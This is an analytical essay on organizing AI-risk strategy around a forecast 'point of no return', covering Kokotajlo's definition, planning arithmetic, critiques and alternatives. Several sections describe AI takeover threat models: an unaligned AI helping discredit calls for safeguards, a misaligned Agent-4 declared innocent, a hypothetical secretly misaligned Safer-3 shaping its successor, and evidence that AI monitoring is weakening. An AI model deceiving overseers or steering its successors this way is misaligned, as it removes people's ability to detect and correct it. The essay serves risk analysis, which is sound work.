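# Objections to organizing AI strategy around a forecast point of no return

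## What a point-of-no-return forecast is and why people plan by it

In writing about AI risk, a point of no return (PONR) is the time after which a given group has lost most of its present ability to reduce that risk. The group can be a research community, a government or one person planning a career. Some AI strategists try to forecast this point and plan backward from it. They care about it more than about the arrival of very powerful AI because they think the point of no return may come earlier, perhaps by years.

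Forecasts of the arrival itself are called AI timelines. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the dates at which AI might reach some level of capability or impact, but in conversation people tend to reduce it to a single year. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, puts the chance of reaching this milestone at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Both estimates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

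Other forecasters also spread their probability over many years. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) called fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. He is unsure how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold such an AI back. Many timelines are for a later and larger milestone, transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change civilization, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

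These forecasts stem from concern about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system is capable enough, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats this loss of control as a route to human extinction, lasting disempowerment of humanity, or a collapse from which civilization does not recover. In one path it describes, people voluntarily put highly capable models in charge of critical systems and later lose control of those systems.

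In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a rough estimate of the risk. He saw about an even chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if it does, about a one in five chance that humans do not stay in charge of their future. Together these give a risk of about 10%. Ord presented the figures as subjective, but anyone who accepts a risk of that size will want to know how long there is to reduce it, and knowing when AI will arrive is not enough to answer that.

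### Kokotajlo's definition

The usual text on the subject is a short 2020 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project. He thinks planners should look for "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk." That day comes earlier than the takeover people imagine, in which AI systems have firm political control and a monopoly on force. He describes three situations in which it is already too late even though no AI governs anything.

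In one scenario, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent but not released it, and nobody knows how to align it. Rival developers will soon have their own version. There isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will build and deploy theirs, and only another unaligned system will be strong enough to oppose an unaligned system. The conquest may take years, but the people worried about it can no longer change the outcome.

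In another scenario, weak, narrow AIs, none of them superhuman, have spread through the economy and are speeding up progress. Capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for making AI safe, and so many people are making money that it is politically impossible to slow the technology down or keep it out of positions of power. The people who saw the danger wish they had done the safety research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

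In the remaining case, AI is good at persuasion but still not very capable otherwise. Political factions with more money and data than the people worried about AI also have better persuasion tools, and they use them until every issue becomes tribal. This leaves governments and AI projects with no attention for AI risk. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community working to reduce AI risk falls apart, or becomes worse at seeking the truth and finding plans that matter.

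Only the story of the unreleased agent involves misaligned AI in the full sense. In the other two, the AI may have no aims of its own, and humans do the damage by making money or winning arguments. So a forecast of the point of no return is in large part a forecast about politics and institutions. A graph of AI capability can help a planner estimate when rival developers will catch up, but it is much less useful for predicting when a legislature will stop listening.

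Influence here means how much a person or group can still change the probability of a bad outcome. Kokotajlo allowed in the post that it may decline over several years rather than vanish on one day, and that the decline may have begun already. He measures the loss from the present, so even if a group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return is when it loses most of what it has left, as he explained in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*. People dispute whether such a gradual decline contains a "point".

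Kokotajlo credited the idea to Ord. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord explained what he counts as a catastrophe when he gives his odds for the century. Some disasters have delayed effects. Warming, for example, could pass a threshold long before it brings down a civilization. Ord said that in such cases people should focus on "the time of action", when they can still do something, rather than on the time of the event. In his clearest example, an asteroid, the critical date is the last one on which a program to deflect it could still succeed, or on which people could start to store enough food. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens before impact, because humanity has already lost its future potential, even if everyone is still alive.

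The two ideas are close but not quite the same. Ord means a loss for humanity as a whole. Kokotajlo's "we" is a particular group, which can lose its influence while somebody else could still avert the disaster. Suppose the astronomers who spotted the asteroid lose their funding and their audience two years before the last possible launch date. They have passed their own point of no return, but humanity hasn't passed Ord's because someone else could still launch in time. Kokotajlo's date can therefore come earlier than Ord's, and it depends on which group is meant.

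Kokotajlo later added a correction separating AI-induced points of no return from others, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, that could also leave a group unable to do anything about AI or much else. Discussions of AI timelines should cover only the AI-induced points, but someone making a personal decision, such as whether to start a doctorate, should consider all of them. The date by which someone's work must have an effect is set by whichever point comes first, so it is no later than the AI forecast alone would suggest, and quite possibly sooner.

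### The argument for planning by it

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. Work on AI risk is worth doing only if it pays off while its results can still change the outcome.
2. The people who would use those results may lose most of their influence years before AI visibly rules anything, and years before the milestones that AI timelines usually track.
3. So a piece of work can be finished before those milestones and still come too late.
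4. Therefore, when choosing what to work on, the date to forecast is the earlier one, at which influence runs out.

Lead time is the time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect. Suppose a research project with a lead time of five years starts today, transformative AI arrives in year eight, and the point of no return falls in year four. Someone who plans by the arrival of the AI sees the project finish three years early, while someone who plans by the point of no return sees it finish a year late. By then, the people who could have acted on the results no longer can, even though the results are sound and the AI doesn't exist yet.

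The latest useful start date is the point of no return minus the lead time of the work. Here it is 4 − 5 = −1, so the project should have begun a year ago. The planner who goes by the AI's arrival calculates 8 − 5 = 3 and concludes that the project could wait three more years. Their start dates differ by four years, the gap between the point of no return and the AI's arrival, and a better forecast of transformative AI would not shrink that difference. Lead time also includes adoption as well as research, so if AI companies need another year to adopt the finished method, the lead time is six years and the project should have begun two years ago.

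Nobody knows these dates, so the sensible version of the exercise uses probabilities. In an invented example, the five-year project is worth 10 units if it arrives in time, and a two-year project is worth 5. If there is a 70% chance that the point of no return lies beyond year five and a 95% chance that it lies beyond year two, the long project has an expected value of 7 and the short one 4.75, so the long one is better despite the risk of being late. If the forecast moves closer and those chances fall to 40% and 90%, the expected values become 4 and 4.5, and the short project is better. Planning by a point of no return discounts slow work by an amount that depends on the whole probability distribution, but it doesn't automatically favor whatever is quick.

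The first premise is close to a truism. One can quibble with "only", since a project that misses its date may have produced something usable halfway through, or may be good for something besides AI risk. The second premise is the empirical one. A planner can accept it without believing that influence will vanish early, because the premise is just that it may. Even a 30% chance of this is enough to change the expected value of a five-year project, as the invented numbers show.

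The argument is weakest at its last step. Even if one date matters more than another, people should forecast it only if they can say something useful about it. A good forecast of a slightly wrong date might guide a planner better than a wild guess at the right one. Kokotajlo addressed a form of this worry when he argued against using economic growth as a yardstick. He answered that an imprecise definition that captures what people care about is better than a precise one that misses it. That answer is fair as long as the imprecise definition still separates good plans from bad ones, which it can't do if the date is so vague that every plan looks equally timely or equally late.

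### Why economic growth may give no warning

The problem would be easier if lost influence reliably showed up in some public statistic. World economic growth is the obvious candidate, because many researchers already use it to define powerful AI. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for instance, describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that AI's rise counts as a "slow takeoff", meaning a gradual one, if the economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. People who use such definitions may assume that they have plenty of time until growth picks up.

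Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published in December 2020, argued that this inference is unsafe. Faster growth would be an effect of advances in AI. An AI-induced point of no return would be an effect of advances in AI too. But the two effects may require different capabilities, and each may follow its capabilities after a different delay. In symbols, let *c*₁ be the date when AI can do whatever brings about the point of no return and *d*₁ the delay before it does, and let *c*₂ and *d*₂ stand for the same things in the case of growth. The point of no return comes first whenever

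*c*₁ + *d*₁ < *c*₂ + *d*₂.

The two sides need not be equal. Kokotajlo places the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to happen together. They have to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

He then gives reasons why the left side could be smaller. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to run an economy. They might also be useful at a much higher price. To raise world growth, AI has to do a large share of ordinary jobs, so it must be cheaper than the people who do them now. But a single system that advises a political faction could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth the money.

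Economic growth may also take longer than a takeover. Growth requires new products, factories and chip plants, and the newcomers must displace established firms that have already paid for theirs. Conquest can be faster, as when Cortés took two years in Mexico. An unaligned AI might not even need a conquest, because it can wait once it has neutralized its opponents. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that is unaligned because its safety scheme is defective. It would only have to help persuade the authorities that the scheme works and that the people who want more safeguards are paranoid, by backing up the many respected humans who would be saying this anyway.

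Other routes on his list don't require a scheming AI. An AI company or government project that dismisses the risk could use its own AI systems to win the argument about it. Rival superpowers could hoard their best AI, so that growth doesn't accelerate even though it could. Tools that make it easy to destroy civilization could spread before the tools that enrich it.

Later evidence on the economic delay is mixed. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap between capable AI and its spread through the economy is shorter than three years, and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He compares AI to personal computers, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. A delay of several years would leave plenty of time for a point of no return to come before the economic growth. However, the story about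 neutralized opponents is now dated. In 2020 Kokotajlo could describe the opposition to an unaligned AI as a tiny group of researchers and oddballs who write blog posts. By the middle of 2026, Wiblin notes, more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a call for technical and governance tools to manage the speed of development. An opposition of that size takes longer to discredit, though it could still be wrong about whether a particular safety scheme works.

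Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, with ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution conventionally begins around 1760, and growth took off only around 1850. Kokotajlo argues that by the time anyone could have seen the change in the growth figures, it had long been settled whose power and culture would dominate, and people outside the West could do little about it. The precedent establishes that power can shift decisively while growth stays flat, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Kokotajlo also warns against relying on it, since other historical cases might fit AI as well or better.

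He is similarly careful about the argument as a whole, which he calls inconclusive. He thinks it entirely possible that the point of no return will coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He claims only that growth is a noisy signal of what planners care about. The argument supports that claim, but not the stronger one that the point of no return will come first. Uncertainty about when each will happen is a good reason to doubt that they will coincide, but it gives no reason to expect either one first.

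Kokotajlo gives too little weight to the objection that there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should show up first. He answers that growth accelerates only once AI has automated an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then it may well have automated enough to make at least one point of no return possible. The 30% is illustrative, and the rest is a hunch. He does concede that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world output.

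That concession has turned out to be useful. The AI Futures Project now uses the revenue of the leading AI company as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, though it gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and that they had been growing at a pace nobody could expect to last. Company accounts thus give planners in 2026 a much earlier signal than growth statistics do. But the accounts reflect how capable and popular AI has become, and planners can learn very little from them about whether risk reducers still have any influence.

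### What planning by the date looks like

The idea grew out of conversations about careers, in which AI timelines kept coming up. Kokotajlo wrote his post because he kept explaining the same thing. Someone who spends six years on a degree and then several more reaching a position of influence will have that influence in about a decade. Whether the plan is reasonable depends on how likely it is that they will still be able to use the influence by then. People who organize their strategy around a point of no return ask this about every slow plan, and they become warier of pursuing credentials and seniority as the forecast date moves closer.

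A funder can apply the same test to grants. Endowing a new institute has a long lead time, while paying an existing team to finish something has a short one, and a fund can decide how fast to spend based on how much good its money could do later. In research, the test favors problems whose answers somebody could use before the date over deeper, slower ones. It also affects which questions seem worth studying. In the essay on growth, Kokotajlo defines the "crucial period" as the run-up to the first major AI-induced point of no return. He wants forecasters to ask what the world will be like during that period, including whether smaller failures will have given people something to learn from, whether there will be many AI projects or a few, whether the systems will be varied or all be copies of one model, and whether the public will be alarmed. These questions focus on the period before the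 point of no return because that is when the answers could still help anyone.

Political campaigns use dates too, but their lead times are harder to estimate, since passing a law requires a majority and a treaty requires another government's agreement. One example is Kokotajlo's recent scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also faster and cheaper. The agreement moves its arrival from around 2030 to 2040. American presidential candidates debate the options in 2028, and the winner carries out the policy they argued for. By then, Kokotajlo already regretted that hardly anything important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because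 it would make the deal easier to get.

The worked example treats the point of no return as fixed in year four, but in reality people can move it. If they delayed it until year ten, the five-year project that was a year too late would have five years to spare. Slow work and attempts at delay therefore make each other more valuable, and it would be a mistake to drop every slow project because the default date is near. How much slow work to keep depends on how likely the delay is.

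The published forecasts don't give a date for a point of no return. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* instead gives dates for the Automated Coder, for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and for superintelligence. Because its forecasters assume that development goes as fast as it technically can, they leave out the political choices on which a point of no return largely depends. A planner who wants to date the point of no return has to work it out from a capability forecast and many guesses about institutions.

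Some campaigners think planning by forecast is a distraction. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argued in her 2025 post *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to timelines make no difference to someone with a strong intervention, and that a plan which every small update can upset is probably too finicky to work on. She accepts that not every policy proposal is as robust as a pause, and that a good estimate can be worth making. Her argument illustrates the limits of the method, because a forecast date matters to a choice only if the options have different lead times or the better option changes somewhere in the plausible range. A more exact forecast is of little use to someone who would demand a pause this year under any forecast, but it may greatly help someone choosing between a doctorate and a job at an AI company.

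Under this framing, people in that second position base many decisions on a single uncertain date. Critics object that nobody can define such a date and that people can know it only in hindsight. They also object that the framing leads some people to give up and others to rush and squander their credibility, that it can be used to justify drastic action by one actor, and that it treats the deadlines of different people and institutions as one.

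## Can the point be defined at all?

The main conceptual criticism of the framing came from a reviewer who agreed with its practical lesson, that the time to prevent something is before it happens. LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI risk, held a review of its 2020 posts that ended in early 2022, and the reviewer wrote there about Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The reviewer thought the point of no return was a feature of somebody's planning, but Kokotajlo had written about it as if it were a feature of the world. The reviewer called this the mind projection fallacy, or mistaking a property of one's own model for a property of the thing modeled.

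If the point of no return depends on which work the planner has in mind, the planner can't determine its date first and then subtract the lead time to decide when to start.

### The falling ball

The reviewer asked readers to imagine a 1 kg ball falling and accelerating at 9.8 m/s². Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground without knowing what is available to stop it. With a net of limited strength, there is a definite moment after which the ball is moving too fast to catch, and a stronger net makes that moment later.

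The reviewer stated the net's limit as a force, which needs a small correction, since gravity pulls on the ball with the same force all the way down. What grows is the ball's momentum, its mass times its velocity. A ball of mass *m* dropped from rest has a velocity of *gt* after *t* seconds, so its momentum is *mgt*. If the net can stop a momentum of at most *p*, the last moment at which it works is

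*t* = *p* / (*mg*).

For a 1 kg ball, this is *p*/9.8 seconds, which is the reviewer's answer with the units corrected. A real net might fail because of the energy it must absorb. That would change the formula, but the deadline would still depend on the net.

Suppose someone drops the ball from 44.1 meters, so it lands after three seconds if air resistance is negligible. A net that can stop 9.8 kg·m/s works only for the first second. A net twice as strong works for the first two. With one that can stop 29.4 kg·m/s or more, it isn't too late until the ball lands.

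The reviewer objected mainly to how people use the date. It would be odd, the reviewer wrote, to treat the moment when catching becomes impossible as an independent fact and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. Suppose a light net stops 9.8 kg·m/s and is ready after half a second, while a heavy one stops 24.5 kg·m/s but takes 2.2 seconds to set up. A buyer who thinks of the light net first will put the point of no return at one second and reject the heavy net as 1.2 seconds too late. But the heavy net works until 2.5 seconds, so it would be ready with 0.3 seconds to spare. If the light net then tears, the buyer has no other net, having rejected the heavy one because of a deadline that applied only to the light one.

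The solution is to work out a separate deadline for each option. A group's point of no return is then the latest of these deadlines, when its last workable option expires. This definition is sound, but someone planning a single project needs to know the latest date it can start, which is the project's own deadline minus its lead time. A study written for legislators, for example, is too late once legislators have stopped listening, even if the researchers could still persuade an AI company. The group's point of no return only puts an upper limit on the project's start date.

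A discussion of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) gives an example with AI in place of the ball. In one of the scenario's endings, people catch a misaligned system called Agent-4 and then declare it innocent. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* (2025) put the point of no return at that verdict. Had nobody caught Agent-4, the commenter would have put it earlier, at decisions such as spending too little computing power on alignment checks. Whether the verdict comes too late or just in time thus depends on whether people can catch the system.

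The answer can become absurd if too many interventions count as possible. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange pointed out that people always "could" sit down at a computer and type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence, so in that sense there is basically no point of no return. But nobody knows that code, so a usable definition has to include only options the group could realistically find and carry out. That requires a judgment about the group's knowledge, money and competence as well as about AI.

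### Why there might be no point to find

Naming the interventions would settle the matter for a ball. The reviewer doubted that it would for AI, because influence over real events is much more complicated. Causal models lie on a continuum of detail, and the more detailed ones are harder to learn but reveal more ways to intervene. If this complexity reduced to one moment at which everything went wrong, that would be a surprising empirical fact that needed explaining.

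The reviewer then gave examples of how humanity had already lost some of its chance. It lost some when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, didn't drop everything to work on alignment. It lost some because Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who worried about machines evolving, and Charles Babbage, who designed an early computer, were two people instead of one. It even lost some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The reviewer argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should believe that most of the loss has already happened, and that there is no reason to expect a simple answer about when.

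The list is partly a joke, but it is a problem for any definition that includes all the influence anyone ever had. Another commenter suggested that if AI can't be aligned at all, the point of no return was 1837, because Babbage might have kept quiet. Such dates are useless for planning, but they weaken the concept less than they seem to, because a planner in 2026 can't change what Babbage did. The remaining objection is that if influence has been gradually declining for centuries, it is unclear why the rest should disappear all at once.

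The reviewer also complained that Kokotajlo had treated gradual loss as an afterthought. In the reviewer's view, the loss is in fact gradual, and any point can only approximate it.

### Four replies

Kokotajlo himself gave the most direct reply, that the word "we" in the definition already supplies the missing reference. Someone else in the exchange added that the post's first sentence is about an ability to do something. This partly answers the objection. Naming the group rules out many interventions, since a dozen researchers can't order an air force to do anything, but it leaves open which of the remaining ones they would use. The same researchers have different deadlines depending on whether they work on alignment methods, lobby or learn to detect misaligned systems. To complete the definition, Kokotajlo would have to specify a set of actions as well as a group, and the post doesn't do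 this.

He also agreed with the reviewer that the point of no return is part of the planner's model of the world rather than the world itself. He said he had never believed otherwise, whatever impression his wording gave, and he thought most readers knew it too. The reviewer distrusted this answer because an author who had fully understood the problem would, in the reviewer's view, have written a different post.

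Both of them concede too much here, because something can be relative without being subjective. Once somebody has chosen a net, the ball's deadline is as much a fact about the world as its mass, and the buyer can get it wrong. The same holds for AI, although the answer is much harder to calculate. The reviewer said that an AI historian could put an exact timestamp on the day AI takes over, whereas the date of the point of no return depends on assumptions about what people might have done. Another participant replied that the historian would still have learned something real about human options. An AI that gains power gradually, while people might still stop it, has to keep track of what they can do.

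The concession means that two forecasters who give 2029 and 2034 as the point of no return may agree about everything that will happen and differ only about which responses they count as available. Unless they list those responses, nobody can tell whether they disagree about what will happen. Elmore made a broader version of this complaint in *Enough about AI timelines*, where she asked what timelines are leading up to anymore and listed the point of no return as one candidate.

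A third participant read the point more charitably, as a toy model that illustrates the difference between preventing an event and the event itself. In the film *Armageddon*, for example, what matters is whether the heroes blow up the asteroid early enough for it to miss. The reviewer answered that an author who uses a toy model should say so, and Kokotajlo offered to add the words if the post got further in the review. That would answer the reviewer's complaint, but calling the point a toy model defends the concept only if the approximation is good. People use the model to compare research projects, so it fails if it ranks two of them wrongly.

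Kokotajlo's remaining reply was that most of the loss can't lie in the past, by definition, because he measures it from the present.

### The cost of measuring from the present

The present is the right baseline for a decision made today. Nobody can use influence that is already gone, so the comparison can leave out the ancient Greeks. The drawback is that this baseline always places the point of no return in the future, however much influence the group has already lost.

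Let *I*(*t*) be the group's influence at time *t*, and let *s* be the time at which it makes its forecast. If losing "most" of its influence means losing more than half, the point of no return is the first time after *s* when *I*(*t*) falls below half of *I*(*s*). Suppose the group's influence halves every four years. In 2026, it forecasts a point of no return in 2030. In 2030, it makes a new forecast with its current influence as the baseline and gets 2034. By 2038, it has an eighth of its 2026 influence, and its newest forecast is still four years away. The group could continue this way until it had almost no influence left, without ever reaching its forecast point of no return.

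Gains in influence produce a different odd result. A group's influence might be 10 today, rise to 30 in two years after a successful campaign, and fall to 12 by year four. Measured against today's level, the group never passes a point of no return, because its influence never falls below 5. But if the baseline is year two, it passes one before year four, because 12 is less than half of 30, even though 12 is more than it started with.

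So the date moves when a group loses or regains influence, even if nothing about AI has changed. A forecaster can easily prevent this by fixing the baseline in writing, for example at half of the influence the group had in January 2026. The forecast then no longer moves and can turn out right or wrong. But Kokotajlo's guarantee no longer holds, since a group that keeps using the 2026 baseline may find in 2032 that it passed the point in 2030 and still has something worth doing.

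The definition also doesn't match the phrase "no return", because a group can lose most of its influence and later get it back. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* raised this about the essay's "soft" point, at which people could still switch AI off but no longer have the will. The commenter objected that political will fluctuates, and asked in what sense there is a point of no return. One example was a labor market so badly damaged by AI that voters put opponents of AI in power, although the commenter admitted that a four-year election cycle might be too slow.

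The essay's author answered that the term applies only when there is no going back, meaning that everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains. A year in which nobody happens to want regulation wouldn't count. This definition is better than one based on a low level of influence because it requires a mechanism that prevents recovery, such as AI companies controlling the institutions that could have restrained them. It also demands much more of a forecaster, who has to predict both that influence will fall and that whatever brought it down will keep it there.

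### Replacing the point

In September 2022 Kokotajlo published a post titled "Replacement for PONR concept". It proposes "crunch time", the period in which it is relatively more important to aim for direct effects than to do P2B. The term P2B comes from *P₂B*, an essay on planning, and stands, recursively, for "Plan to P2B Better". It covers every step that leaves a planner better placed to plan and act later, such as gathering information, acquiring resources or persuading other people to share the goal. A doctorate, for example, is mostly P2B, while getting an AI company to adopt a finished safety method is a direct effect.

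With this definition, Kokotajlo stopped trying to forecast the loss of influence. Crunch time is a period, so it doesn't need a last moment. The definition compares two ways of spending effort at the same point in time, so it needs no baseline in the past or present. It includes the reference to kinds of action that the reviewer had found missing. It is also closer to the career decisions that prompted the idea, since someone considering graduate school wants to know whether to keep preparing or to start.

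Part of the old problem remains, though. Preparation stops being worthwhile when its benefits would arrive too late to use, and to judge that, a planner still has to estimate how much influence will be left in five or ten years. The concept of crunch time is also less informative about when influence ends. The months before an important vote may be crunch time even if there will be another vote in two years and nobody's influence has run out.

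*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) found that the replacement is open to some of the same doubts as the original. It describes crunch time as a period dense with decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out, giving more weight to those that are important and easy to influence. There may be no such period, because the most important decisions may already have happened, or their importance may decline gradually as humanity loses power. There may also be several such periods, with quiet stretches between them. And a crunch time of one day would require such different preparations from one of five years that using the same term for both might not be useful.

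### Influence as a curve

Another proposal, from a LessWrong commenter, replaces the single point with the span of time in which the probability of an existential catastrophe rises fastest. The commenter also saw a problem with this approach, which seems to assume that at each moment there is a true probability of catastrophe, independent of what any observer believes and uncertain only because people haven't yet chosen what to do.

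A planner can avoid that assumption by using their own probabilities and comparing two courses of action. Let *D*(*t*) be the probability of catastrophe if the group does nothing from time *t* onward, and *B*(*t*) the probability if it does the best it can from a stated list of interventions. Then

*I*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)

is the group's influence, and the rate of loss is how fast *I*(*t*) is falling. In an invented case, a group thinks in 2027 that the risk is 30% if it does nothing and 20% if it does its best, so it has 10 percentage points of influence. If the corresponding figures in 2031 are 30% and 28%, it has 2 points left and has lost most of what it had. The list of interventions is part of the calculation, as the falling ball requires.

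The commenter's original suggestion also needs changing, because the formula shows that risk can rise fast while influence grows. If the figures in 2029 were 50% and 35%, the danger would be much greater than in 2027, but the group would have 15 points of influence instead of 10. A planner who treated the steepest rise in risk as the point of no return would give up in the year when their work mattered most.

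These numbers are hard to estimate, and a group will be tempted to estimate *B*(*t*) in its own favor. But the curve addresses nearly all of the reviewer's criticism. It explicitly depends on a set of interventions, it allows for gradual loss, and it includes past losses only through their effect on its current height. A point of no return, if there is one, appears as a steep drop in the curve.

### How steep the drop has to be

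A date treats a group's influence as intact before it and gone after it. Whether this does any harm depends on how the influence actually declines. Suppose one group keeps all its influence for four and a half years, then loses it at a steady rate over the next year. A second group loses influence at a steady rate from now until it has none left in ten years. Both groups will have lost half their influence five years from now, so by Kokotajlo's measure they have the same point of no return.

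They should still make different plans. Each can choose between a project worth 10 that finishes at year four and one worth 20 that finishes at year six. A project's value falls in proportion to the influence lost by the time it finishes.

| | Influence falls within one year | Influence falls over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Influence left at year four | 100% | 60% |
| Influence left at year six | 0% | 40% |
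| Value of the project worth 10, finished at year four | 10 | 6 |
| Value of the project worth 20, finished at year six | 0 | 8 |

Planning around the date leads both groups to choose the quicker project, which is a mistake for the group with gradual losses. It also gives that group no reason to hurry in the early years. For that group, a project worth 10 is worth 9 if it finishes at year one and only 6 if it finishes at year four, though both dates fall before the "point".

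Using a probability distribution over dates avoids much of this problem. Suppose a group expects to lose all its influence on a single day, which is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. The chance that it still has its influence at year four is 60%, so a project worth 10 that finishes then has an expected value of 6. The figure is the same for the group whose influence declines steadily over ten years. A planner choosing between projects by expected value can therefore treat the 60% as either the chance of having full influence or the share of influence that will remain. So the continuum objection is strong against naming a year but weak against using a distribution, as the sensible version of the method does.

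The two readings lead to different decisions when people can revise their plans. A group that fears a sudden loss and reaches year four unharmed still has all its influence and can go on much as before. A group with gradual losses has 60% of its influence left by then and knows it. To delay the loss, the first group would try to prevent a particular event, while the second would try to slow many small losses.

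The reviewer asked why influence should collapse at a point, and the stories in Kokotajlo's post only partly explain this. The one about an unreleased superhuman agent gives a good reason to expect a sharp drop, because the time left depends on how soon rivals finish their own version, and their deployment closes most options at once. The one about narrow AIs spreading through the economy gives hardly any reason to expect a sharp drop. Opposition to regulation grows with the money people are making, and there is no obvious month in which it becomes unbeatable, so a date describes that future badly.

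Influence may also rise before it falls. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that if AI takes longer to arrive, people who want to make it go well can build up more resources before the critical period. *Slowing AI* considers what makes time near the end more or less valuable. One use it lists for that time is paying the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, which is possible only once the critical model exists. If such late opportunities are large, a group's influence peaks shortly before it vanishes. That would help those who defend setting a date for the point of no return, because a curve that peaks and then collapses looks more like a step than one that has been falling since Babbage.

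Neither side has measured such a curve. Which side is right depends on how long most of the influence takes to disappear, compared with how far apart the competing projects would finish. If influence disappears within a year and the choice is between a two-year project and a seven-year one, a date is a good enough approximation, and treating the loss as a continuum, as the reviewer does, changes little. If influence disappears over ten years and the projects finish two years apart, relying on a date will often lead to choosing the wrong project.

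## Can the date be known in time to use it?

A planner who has defined the point of no return still has to say when it will come, and critics doubt that anyone can. They argue that a group can recognize its point of no return only in hindsight, perhaps years later, if at all, so the date can't help planners decide what to start today.

People might fail to notice a point of no return when it passes, and they might also be unable to forecast it. Failing to notice it need not prevent planning, because a planner can work from good odds, just as a life insurer can price policies without knowing when any one customer will die. But insurers get their odds from mortality tables, which are compiled from recorded deaths. If nobody can tell when a point of no return has passed, it is hard to see how forecasters would learn whether their odds were any good.

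### Would anyone notice?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", that start from roughly the same premises. The commenter put the point of no return in the race ending, the one with Agent-4, at the verdict of innocence. The people in the story couldn't recognize that moment, because they believe they have just looked for a danger and found none. If the point came earlier, at a decision to skimp on alignment checks, nobody making that decision would have had a reason to remember the date.

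The point of no return would be harder to recognize in the slowdown ending. There, people build a series of systems they consider safe, and one of them, Safer-3, helps design the next, Safer-4. The same commenter pointed out that if Safer-3 were secretly misaligned and built Safer-4 to serve its own agenda, this ending would contain a point of no return too. The published story has no such twist, and it acknowledges making optimistic assumptions about alignment. But the characters would see much the same thing in both versions, a trusted system doing good work on its successor.

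In the commenter's view, the point of no return is the moment when even the people in charge can no longer find out that a system is misaligned, or can no longer act on it. If they lose the ability to find out, they can't rely on their usual tests to detect that loss.

A story can show only that this is possible. The best current evidence on whether people would notice a loss of control comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is now commonly another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. AISI has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible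 and found that many are weakening, some faster than it expected when it published a warning on the subject in May 2026.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) partly supports the objection. It also mentions recent incidents in which AI agents didn't behave as intended, one of them during the institute's own testing. People caught those incidents, so monitoring still works to some degree, and the institute was able to measure its decline. A planner who can't observe the point of no return may still be able to observe that the means of detecting it are getting worse, which would be an advance warning.

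Even a large change can take a long time to become public knowledge. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR published the estimate on November 5, 2026, about 13 months after the speed-up began. Some observers had suspected as much from what the companies were saying. Still, if a group's point of no return had depended on that acceleration, the point could have passed before outsiders had an estimate of the speed-up.

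The "soft" point, at which people could still turn AI systems off but no longer will, is also hard to date, even though it doesn't depend on any system's hidden aims. In the discussion of the 2025 essay, one commenter thought it had clearly already happened. Another mentioned that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying users because the public liked it, but this commenter placed the real point elsewhere. A third thought governments could still find the will to act. All three had the same public facts but disagreed about which changes of heart were still possible, and only later events can settle that.

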